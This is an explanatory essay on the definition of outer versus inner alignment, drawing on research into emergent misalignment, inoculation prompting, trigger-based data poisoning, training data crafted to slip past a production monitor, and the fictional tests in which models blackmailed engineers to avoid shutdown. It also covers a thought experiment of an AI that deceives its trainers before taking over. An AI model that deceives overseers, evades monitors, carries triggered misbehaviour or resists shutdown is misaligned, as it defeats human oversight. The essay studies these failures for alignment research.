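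Under the prior-inclusive definition, the verdict depends on whether "training distribution" means an endless supply of such examples or the 146 that existed. An endless supply would override almost any prior, but with 146 examples, the model's existing tendency to write code that passes tests after talking about them may decide the outcome. In addition, the labels were perfect only for the final answers, so if the loss also covered the reasoning, it trained the model to reproduce text that nobody had approved.

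### The same answers under a different instruction

Changing the prompt can also reduce bad behaviour. In the best-known test case, Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) also found it under other conditions, including reinforcement learning.

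Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, described two control runs in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*. The model showed no misalignment when the team trained it on secure code instead of insecure code. It also showed practically none when they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it and gave a reason. Both a malicious programmer and a helpful teacher might write insecure code, but the teacher is a much better explanation when the user has asked for it and given a reason.

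Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a technique in *Inoculation Prompting*. They kept the training requests and answers the same but added a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation) that asks for the unwanted trait. They then tested the trained model without that prompt. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 for three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking, and odd but harmless tastes such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow habit in each dataset. Prompts of a similar form that didn't describe the bad behaviour had no such effect.

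In a simpler case, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in capitalised Spanish. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model used both Spanish and capitals. When the training data included the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often in capitals.

A follow-up with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, comes closest to varying the prior. The researchers first taught the model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. They then fine-tuned it on capitalised Spanish answers with the prompt "You are Bob." This worked about as well as naming Spanish outright, but only in a model that had already learned about Bob. Earlier training therefore changed the effect of the same data. The prompt about Alice worked less well, and nobody has explained why.

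Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, describe the method as changing the instructions to fit a flawed training signal, where developers would usually try to repair the signal. They tested it in four settings, usually with at least five training runs each:

| Model | Flaw in the training data | Effect of a suitable instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | All the code answers pass only the visible test | More correct solutions, less hacking |
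| Llama 3 8B | Restaurant reviews that mention ambience always have high ratings | Recovers most of the lost accuracy |
| Gemma 2B | The user's proposed answer is always right | Usually less agreement with wrong answers |
| Qwen 2 7B | Persuasive forum replies are also toxic | Less harassment, slightly more persuasion |

The restaurant data resemble the red-door maze. In training, a model can predict whether a review's rating is high or low from whether the review mentions ambience. Wichers and colleagues reversed this correlation in the test data. Telling the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambience made it rely less on ambience afterwards, even though every training review still fit the pattern. Instructions about an unrelated topic, such as shoe size, did much worse.

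The method's success can depend heavily on the wording of the instruction. In the Gemma setting, an instruction to "behave as if" the user's answer was correct worked much better than one to "respond as if" it was. In four of the five cases checked, instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training also tended to prevent it better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, the Qwen coding model, none of the instructions drew out any hacking before training, so they could not be compared on that basis to choose a prompt.

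Inoculation changes neither the loss function nor the answers, so on a narrow reading of "objective" it can't improve outer alignment. But if the objective is the whole rule that connects inputs to answers, the new instruction changes that rule from "write code that passes only the visible test" to "write such code when asked", which is what an obedient assistant would do. On this reading, changing the data changes the objective, as it does with relabelling.

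If the definition includes the data, the specification fails Wentworth's standard both before and after inoculation, even though the model trained with inoculation behaves better. Before inoculation, the training data paired ordinary coding requests with hacks. Afterwards, every training request includes the inoculation instruction, so ordinary requests have zero probability, and a model could score perfectly in training whatever it did with them. The model's earlier habits determine how it answers ordinary requests, so the change counts as an improvement in outer alignment only if the definition also includes the prior.

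Tan and colleagues could still bring out the misalignment in inoculated models with other system prompts. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that inoculated GPT-4.1 models misbehave even under some benign system prompts. The training had made the misbehaviour conditional on a context, and similar contexts can occur in deployment.

The original finding also raises the question of whether the prior explains why training on insecure code produces general malice, when the model could learn only to write insecure code. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model learns a narrow solution if the loss includes an added KL term. Without that term, training favours the general solution, which achieves a lower loss and is more robust to disturbance. The general solution also has more influence on the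 kind of text that models learn from in pretraining, their first and longest stage of training. The KL term, like other penalties, can count as part of the objective or part of the prior.

Comparing these studies takes some care. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that a reported misalignment rate depends on the dataset, the model and the training setup. It also warns that a model may give worse answers because it has lost ability, and that a careless test could count those answers as misaligned.

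### The same fine-tuning on a different starting model

Two designers who write different rewards for red-door mazes get identical networks. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Chloe Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) produced the opposite case, in which identical fine-tuning led to different values. They started from Llama 3.1-8B, which had only been pretrained, and fine-tuned it on chats that express preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences are consistent with a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value at all.

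Before this fine-tuning, they trained two copies of the model, each on documents about a different "model spec", a text that describes how a model should behave. One spec attributed the cheese preferences to affordability and the other to loyalty to America. After fine-tuning on the same cheese chats, the first model preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The result held over four training seeds. Models that got the documents without the cheese chats showed the values less strongly, so the documents alone don't fully account for the result.

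The same method worked on a more serious problem. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall in *Teaching Claude Why* that models from across the industry had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid shutdown. In a related test, a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and can do something harmful to prevent this. Chloe Li and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models on short conversations that contained no such situation, both with and without first training them on documents about a relevant spec.

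| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, harmful actions | Qwen3-32B, harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as much fine-tuning data to reach a similar result. When the researchers increased the data to as many as 80,000 examples, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents, provided the examples included reasoning. A prior's influence should shrink in this way as the data increases. But both versions were near zero by then, so the test may have been too easy to show a remaining difference.

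In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) made their change even earlier, pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misaligned systems raised them. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

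It is still unclear how well such effects last. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) surveys several studies of adding documents between pretraining and fine-tuning. In one, the benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning. In another, they tended to disappear when developers trained the model to reason, and there was no clear improvement on realistic tasks.

Under the objective-only definition, the two cheese runs get the same verdict because they use the same loss. They also get the same verdict under the data-inclusive definition if "the data" means the cheese chats. Under the prior-inclusive definition, the runs have different specifications, and a designer who wanted affordability would call only one of them outer aligned.

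A defender of the data-inclusive definition could fairly argue that the documents are training data, not part of the prior. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) says that documents of this kind create "positive initial behavioral priors", but developers choose them in the same way as any other text. Counting them as data still doesn't satisfy the requirement that every optimal policy be aligned. A model could predict the documents about affordability perfectly, express the right cheese preferences and still choose the most expensive painting. The outcome depended on how the network connected the two kinds of text, and that connection isn't in the data.

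### Harmless-looking data

Two recent experiments suggest that if the specification includes the training data, it will be difficult to check the specification by checking the data. In one, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked a Claude model for training examples that would misalign a small research model without alerting a monitor. The monitor resembled the ones that Anthropic, Claude's developer, runs in production. With enough attempts, Claude succeeded. Training data can therefore pass this kind of monitor and still make a model misaligned. The experiment doesn't show how often such data would occur by accident, because Claude could practise against the monitor, which was one of several defences.

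In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of a training example can depend on the other examples in the data. They kept a set of "poisoned" examples fixed, all of which shared a distinctive feature or trigger, and added clean examples without it. This made the models more likely to show the unwanted trait when the trigger was present, even though the poisoned examples were now a smaller share of the data.

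The clearest case is a small network trained to classify handwritten digits. Its training data included 500 poisoned images, which were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7. The data also included correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. The network classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%, so the amount of data did not cause the rise.

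Language models behaved similarly. One experiment trained Qwen3-8B on poisoned examples, all of which were reward hacks under an inoculation prompt. After training on these alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before any training. The rate was 15.7% when poisoned examples made up only 20% of a dataset of the same size and the rest were ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt. Under the ordinary prompt, it stayed at 4.5%. Inoculation had kept the misalignment out of normal use, but the inoculation prompt now triggered it.

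Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Suppose a model outputs $u\,t+v\,b$, where $t$ is 1 if the input belongs to the training task and $b$ is 1 if it has the trigger. The output is the strength of the unwanted trait. Poisoned examples have $t=b=1$ and a target of 1, so any $u$ and $v$ that add up to 1 will fit them. A penalty decides between these solutions. The trigger is usually a small detail, so responding to it takes a larger change in the model, and the penalty on $v$ is heavier. Their illustrative numbers make it 30 times as heavy:

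$$\min_{u+v=1}\,(u^2+30\,v^2)\quad\Rightarrow\quad u=\tfrac{30}{31}\approx0.97,\qquad v=\tfrac{1}{31}\approx0.03$$

The model's output depends almost entirely on the task, so it is only 0.03 on an input that has the trigger but comes from outside the task. Once clean examples are added, with $t=1$, $b=0$ and a target of 0, an exact fit requires $u=0$ and therefore $v=1$. The model then outputs 1 on the same input, even though none of the added examples contained the trigger.

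This account doesn't explain why one language model picked up a trait without any clean data once there were enough poisoned examples. It also leaves out the optimiser. In one experiment, models trained with AdamW, a standard optimiser that adapts its step size for each parameter, learned to answer in German when the trigger was present, but models trained with plain gradient descent on random batches never did. In another experiment, models trained with plain gradient descent did learn the trait, but it no longer depended on the trigger. The loss and the data were the same for both optimisers, so the optimiser's contribution to the prior changed the result.

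The fault in the digit experiment is hard to locate in one component. Both runs use the same loss function and the same 500 wrong labels, which one could also describe as a wrong objective. Neither training set contains patched 5s, 6s, 8s or 9s, so a network with a perfect training score could classify them in any way. The objective-only and data-inclusive definitions therefore can't distinguish the run with 9.8% errors from the run with 60.5%. The prior-inclusive definition can, which supports Wentworth's remark that one has to treat the objective, data and prior as a unit. But a unit is harder to inspect than its parts. A developer who tested the poisoned set and the clean set separately might find little wrong with either, and would have to train on the mixture to find the problem.

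## Whether failures need to be sorted into outer and inner at all

In the digit experiment, the wrong labels, the clean images and the network's bias toward some solutions all contributed to the errors. Some alignment researchers think it is a mistake to ask whether a failure like this was outer or inner. If they are right, nobody has to decide whether outer alignment includes the training data and the prior.

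### The pull-request quiz

Rohin Shah made this case in January 2023 with a quiz he had given to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In the quiz, developers train an AI system to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Human programmers review each request, and the system earns a reward when they merge it. During training, the programmers always judge correctly whether a request is useful. After deployment, the system builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging requests that only add useless print statements.

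In a deceptive version of the quiz, the training is the same, but the system noticed that it was in training and wrote useful pull requests to trick people into thinking it was helpful. It was already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Most of the researchers called the plain version outer misalignment, and almost all of them called the deceptive version inner misalignment. Shah pointed out that the deceptive version is the plain version with more information. Anyone who is sure that the deceptive version is inner should therefore call the plain version inner or ambiguous.

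A person can consistently give both answers only if they think deception was very unlikely. Let $p$ be the probability that the system was deceiving its trainers, given only the facts in the plain version. If deception always makes a failure inner, then the plain version is outer with probability at most $1-p$. Someone who is 99% confident that it is outer must therefore think that $p$ is at most 1%. Shah expected most people to find deception reasonably likely.

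One reader did think roughly this way, and found the plain version ambiguous but much more likely to be an outer failure. Shah replied that this made sense for someone who attributes outer misalignment to "reward function + training distribution" and inner misalignment to failures of optimisation. That is the position of *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*. Shah would have been surprised if more than one person in his survey held it. This is only his impression of a small group, but it suggests that few working researchers included the training data in the definition of outer alignment.

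Shah guessed that people classify a failure by how its story is told. They say "outer" if the story describes only the training process and "inner" if it describes the model's thinking, although most failures involve both. People may also use "inner" for any deliberate deception. He was less sure that researchers are confused when they have time to think, because those in his group quickly changed their minds in discussion.

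### Sorting by objective and by generalisation

Shah then looked for a way to sort failures that would work. One method compares three objectives: the one the designers have in mind, the design objective they use to build the system, and the one that best describes what the system does. A mismatch between the first two is outer misalignment, and a mismatch between the last two is inner misalignment.

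The quiz doesn't specify the design objective. If it is the quality of a pull request as a programmer judges it, the farms are an inner failure. If it is the probability that a programmer merges the request, the farms score very well on it, so the failure is outer. To choose between these, one has to decide what reward the developers would have given in a situation that never came up. In CoinRun the reward is a simple program, so people agree on what it would be in such a situation.

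A commenter replied to Shah that developers often can find out what the reward would have been, by running the reward function or asking the people who label the data. The commenter objected instead, as Koch and Langosco had, that a reward nobody gave in training had no causal influence on the trained model, and thought it silly to classify the model's failures by it. Shah agreed that this was another good reason to be sceptical. The argument is less convincing when developers are choosing a remedy, because that reward starts to matter once they add the new situations to training, as they did with the moved coins in CoinRun.

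Another way to sort failures, close to Shah's own 2020 division, avoids hypothetical situations. A failure is outer if the feedback on the actual training data was bad, and inner if that feedback was good but the model generalised badly. Shah liked that each kind of failure then has its own remedy. But how a failure is classified depends on what counts as good feedback, as the quiz shows.

| How one sorts | Plain version | Deceptive version |
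|---|---|---|
| Design objective is quality as a programmer judges it | Inner | Inner |
| Design objective is the probability of a merge | Outer | Outer |
| Good feedback rewards only good outputs | Inner | Inner |
| Good feedback rewards only good outputs produced for good reasons | Ambiguous | Outer |
| Most of the researchers | Outer | Inner |

None of the rows before the last one match the researchers' answers. In the fourth row, the deceptive version counts as an outer failure because the programmers rewarded useful requests that the system wrote to trick them.

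One commenter defended the third row for systems that developers train on outward behaviour alone. The system was never rewarded during training for doing something its programmers didn't want, so both versions are inner. The commenter also thought that such training was almost certainly a terrible plan, and that "outer" and "inner" stop being meaningful once rewards also depend on the system's internal thoughts. Shah replied that one could keep the terms by requiring good reasons, but most real failures would still be mixtures. Someone would have to decide how much bad feedback makes a failure outer.

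### Sorting by cause

For mixed cases, Shah turned to an idea of Richard Ngo's. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo (2022) started by checking how the original reward function scores the bad behaviour in the new environment, a test much like the one in the CoinRun work. He was most worried about large shifts, such as from simulations to the real world, where there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward. So he suggested classifying a failure by its main cause, as outer if that was incorrect training rewards and inner if it was the learner's inductive biases.

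A rough measure is how much the developers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the failure. The failure is clearly outer if correcting a few examples would have been enough, and clearly inner if strong biases would have made it very difficult to prevent by changing the rewards.

By this measure, the red-seeker is an inner failure whichever reward the designers wrote, because no change to the rewards in red-door mazes can favour the exit-seeker over it. But the obvious remedy is to add blue-door mazes, which changes neither the learner's biases nor the rewards in the existing mazes. Neither of Ngo's two causes clearly covers the choice of training situations, which Wentworth most wanted to include.

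Ngo accepted that his boundary would move as methods improve. If developers learned to reward a network based on its internal activity, they might be able to penalise attention to colour, and the red-seeker would become an outer failure. He considered this shift an advantage because it makes a failure easier to see and fix. He put tampering with the reward in a separate category because neither "outer" nor "inner" seemed right.

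Ngo prefers to frame the problem in terms of a network's goals, which he defines as internal representations of features of outcomes that strongly correlate with the network's estimates of how good those outcomes are. A network without such representations is neither aligned nor misaligned. For systems that continue to learn after deployment, he also considers how easily new rewards change their goals. If a few corrections would have prevented a disaster, the developers' choice of rewards was mainly responsible. He sees no need for a sharp cutoff between ten training steps and 100,000. He also encourages researchers to switch between framings.

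Shah thought that looking for the main cause was an improvement, but that there is often no single main cause. In the digit experiment, leaving out the added clean images prevented most of the errors, and correcting the wrong labels presumably would have too.

### Training stories

Hubinger had by then proposed a way to describe a training plan without first dividing it into outer and inner parts. Developers write what he calls a training story, which includes a training goal and a training rationale. The goal describes how the model they want would work, and they have to argue that any model fitting that description would be safe. The rationale explains why training would produce that model and not another. It covers the constraints that training imposes, such as fitting the data, and the "nudges" that make the desired model more likely than others that meet the same constraints.

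One of his examples is a cat classifier, where the goal is a network that recognises cats by visual cues like those people use. There is now evidence that image networks rely on different cues, so the story was partly wrong. Developers can learn this because the story describes both how the network works and how well it performs.

For the maze, the goal might be a network that recognises an exit by the shape of its doorway and plans a route there. A red-seeker doesn't fit this description, so it doesn't count against the goal. Wentworth's "for all" requirement still applies, but to every model that fits the description rather than every model with a top score. The red-seeker is a problem for the rationale, because red-door mazes don't exclude it. The developers need either some blue doors or a nudge, such as evidence that the network learns shape more easily than colour. The rationale includes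 the reward, the data and the prior, and nobody has to say which of them belong to outer alignment.

Hubinger came to think that the terms presume a plan to find a loss that would be safe to optimise and then train a model to optimise it. Developers might instead use a loss that would be dangerous to optimise directly, and get a model that doesn't optimise it. Such a plan fails on both outer and inner alignment but can still produce an aligned model. Most of the optimism about GPT-3, which had prompted Kokotajlo's question about training objectives, rested on the hope that the model would generalise in some better way than by pursuing accurate predictions. Hubinger still recommended the terms for plans of the kind they presume.

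Kokotajlo worried that training stories would make it easier for developers to fool themselves. A philosopher can easily find differences between a written objective and human values, so developers who need outer alignment have to admit that they don't have it. With a training story, they might offer a sophisticated version of "It just does what I meant it to do". He didn't put much trust in this intuition, but it fits the fact that the nudges in a story's rationale depend on a network's implicit prior. People understand that prior poorly, so a weak story may be hard to refute.

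### The reward as a chisel

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Alex Turner (2022) questions whether an objective needs to express what its designers want. Turner compares a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. Each reward slightly changes the network's parameters, which affects how the network behaves later. Similarly, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs first gives it a treat for lifting its front paws, even though the trainer doesn't value lifted paws for their own sake.

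Turner also thinks that a perfect match between the model's goal and an evaluation would be dangerous. Suppose developers want diamonds, and they succeed in making an agent that cares only about how many diamonds an evaluator expects from its plans. The agent has a reason to look for plans that the evaluator overrates. Turner is 95% confident that such plans exist for real tasks, because there are so many possible plans. He would rather train an agent that cares about diamonds themselves, because that agent would gain nothing by fooling the evaluator.

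Turner argues that this is possible because people do it. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade is not maximising the output of his brain's reward circuits. A woman who could stimulate an electrode in her own thalamus came close to doing so, and neglected her family and hygiene as a result. Turner concludes that human values are inner alignment failures with respect to those circuits, and that a plan to prevent all such failures excludes the only known way of producing human values. He estimates that this provides about one bit of evidence, which would only double the odds against the outer and inner framing.

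The training experiments give mixed evidence. The simulated hoppers that stayed upright when trained on reversed rewards show that good behaviour can come from rewarding the opposite of what designers want. But the agent that rode its bicycle in circles had a reward for progress towards its goal, much like the dog's treat, and it learned to collect the reward without reaching the goal.

In a dialogue in Turner's essay, an imagined defender of outer alignment observes that developers control a reward function far better than they control the values a network learns. Turner grants this, and he doubts that a precise theory of how training shapes networks will arrive in time. He also agrees that rewarding wins is a sensible way to train a chess program and that, other things being equal, it is better to reward good behaviour. But he rejects the need for a reward that stays correct however hard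 a system optimises it.

An appendix describes a milder definition of outer alignment that Hubinger gave Turner privately. Turner wrote both sides of a dialogue about it, which Hubinger approved as a reasonable picture of his view. In the example, a trainer watches an agent solve mazes and presses a reward button when it touches a gold coin. The same rewards would also fit an agent that wants any metal disk. This ambiguity doesn't matter if the agent ends up wanting gold coins, but Hubinger's side expects that developers would need more data to rule out silver ones. Turner's side adds that if the rewards only have to describe the goal, the means of reaching it must come from inductive biases. So even under a lenient definition that refers only to the reward, the outcome depends on the data and the prior, as in the red-door maze.

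### Outer and inner alignment as steps in a plan

In an interview that Turner quotes, Paul Christiano says that one generally can't look at a system and point to its outer and inner parts. He mostly uses the terms for a two-step plan in which developers first find an objective that captures what people want, and then build a system that has internalised it. Used this way, the terms don't have to classify every failure.

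*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* defends them on similar grounds. In its example, an AI system with the narrow task of answering questions kidnaps people and makes them ask easy ones. A penalty for kidnapping would have prevented this, so the reward seems to be at fault. Yet a reward for correct answers also seems right for the task, which suggests that the system generalised badly. The post proposes stating in advance which problems the reward has to prevent and which the rest of training has to prevent. The definitions of outer alignment then become different ways of dividing the work, and a team can use any of them as long as somebody is responsible for each problem.

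A commenter traced the confusion to two legitimate uses of the words, one for threat models and one for alignment problems. As threat models, outer misalignment means that bad rewards lead to catastrophe, and inner misalignment means that a system pursues bad goals whether or not the rewards were at fault. Developers might address either threat without solving the matching alignment problem, by using AI control, meaning safeguards that limit the damage a misaligned system can do. The post's author agreed that this was probably a better explanation.

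The other use is as a pair of conditions that are together sufficient for safety. Outer alignment then means that outcomes would be good enough if *this particular* system maximised its reward as well as it could, and inner alignment means that the system robustly tries to do so. This lowers the standard that Turner objected to, because the reward only has to withstand optimisation by a system with known abilities. But outer alignment then no longer depends on the objective alone. A system's abilities come from its data and architecture, so the same reward could be outer aligned for one system and not for another.

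Someone else in the discussion wrote that inner misalignment is "basically not a thing" in practice. A commenter replied by pointing to DeepMind's work on undesired goals that arise despite correct rewards. CoinRun is also a clear counterexample, at least in the broad sense of inner alignment.

Shah's own plan keeps the structure of the outer/inner split without using those names. Developers decide what good feedback is, build a process that provides it, and then look for new situations where the system would behave badly and fix those. If good feedback depends on whether the model acts for good reasons, then checking its thinking for deception is part of providing feedback, though people traditionally regard it as inner alignment. He recommends that researchers talk about feedback quality, the data distribution and what the model knows that its overseers don't.

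### When the desired behaviour is in the pretraining data

A division between reward and training process is hard to apply when developers write the behaviour they want into pretraining text. The loss is the usual next-word prediction loss whatever that behaviour is, so an objective-only definition treats training on good documents and training on bad ones the same, as with the two cheese runs.

RogerDearnaley (2025) argued in *The Best Way to Align an LLM* that "safety pretraining", an approach from a paper by Maini, Goyal and colleagues, might have solved inner alignment. Developers pretrain a model on text that includes labelled examples of good and bad behaviour, and later have it generate only the good kind. Dearnaley wrote that a learner exploits any flaw in the ratings during reinforcement learning, whereas in pretraining it copies the distribution it sees. If 99% of the examples are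 good, he would expect roughly 99% good behaviour in similar situations.

He thought that even 90% might be enough, because developers could combine several AIs, for instance by majority vote. If three systems are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. But if they learned from the same data and fail on the same inputs, the majority is still right only 90% of the time.

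Dearnaley concluded that inner alignment had become a matter of curating a dataset. He used "outer alignment" for working out what human values are, which he regarded as largely solved because language models learn so much about them from ordinary text. Under the data-inclusive definition, however, curating the dataset is outer alignment. People could therefore agree about everything a developer should do and still disagree about whether that work solves outer or inner alignment.

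One commenter asked RogerDearnaley to correct his title because the method doesn't affect how generalisation works, which was what the commenter meant by inner alignment. RogerDearnaley answered that inner alignment is the problem of pointing an optimiser at a chosen target, and that pretraining does this with less risk of misgeneralisation, but he reworded the title as a question. He had already conceded in a footnote that in sufficiently new situations the training set may not imply any one correct behaviour, so the model becomes unpredictable. Readings that define GPT-3's objective by its dataset may also fail to specify one correct behaviour in such situations.

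Steven Byrnes raised a different problem in the comments, which is that pretraining may not be enough to produce the most capable systems, such as an AI that could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue. If such systems require reinforcement learning, advice to avoid it amounts to advice not to build them. Dearnaley replied that developers could use a classifier to label examples as good enough or not, then train on the labeled examples. Byrnes doubted that anyone could collect examples of a business plan that nobody has thought of yet.

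Another commenter was disappointed by the robustness results in the paper, which give the percentage of attacks that got a model to produce harmful output:

| Model | Before safety fine-tuning | After safety fine-tuning | After further training on maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining, filtered generation | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

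The harmless maths problems undid most of the safety fine-tuning in every model. The standard model returned to 88% of its original rate, and the best model to 72%. Dearnaley stressed that the best model was still only about a fifth as vulnerable as the standard one. Pretraining lowered the rate to which the models returned, but did little to stop them from returning.

By 2026, Dearnaley was describing his title as intentionally provocative. He actually thought there had been a significant advance, with research suggesting that enough pretraining data can cut misaligned behaviour about fivefold but not to zero. A commenter objected that better proxies are still proxies, like people's evolved drives.

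Developers can still ask Shah's question about the training data of such models, which is whether the documents showed the wrong behaviour or the model generalised badly from the right behaviour. The two answers call for different remedies when the training data consists of rewards, but with pretraining text, developers would respond to either answer mainly by editing the documents and training again.
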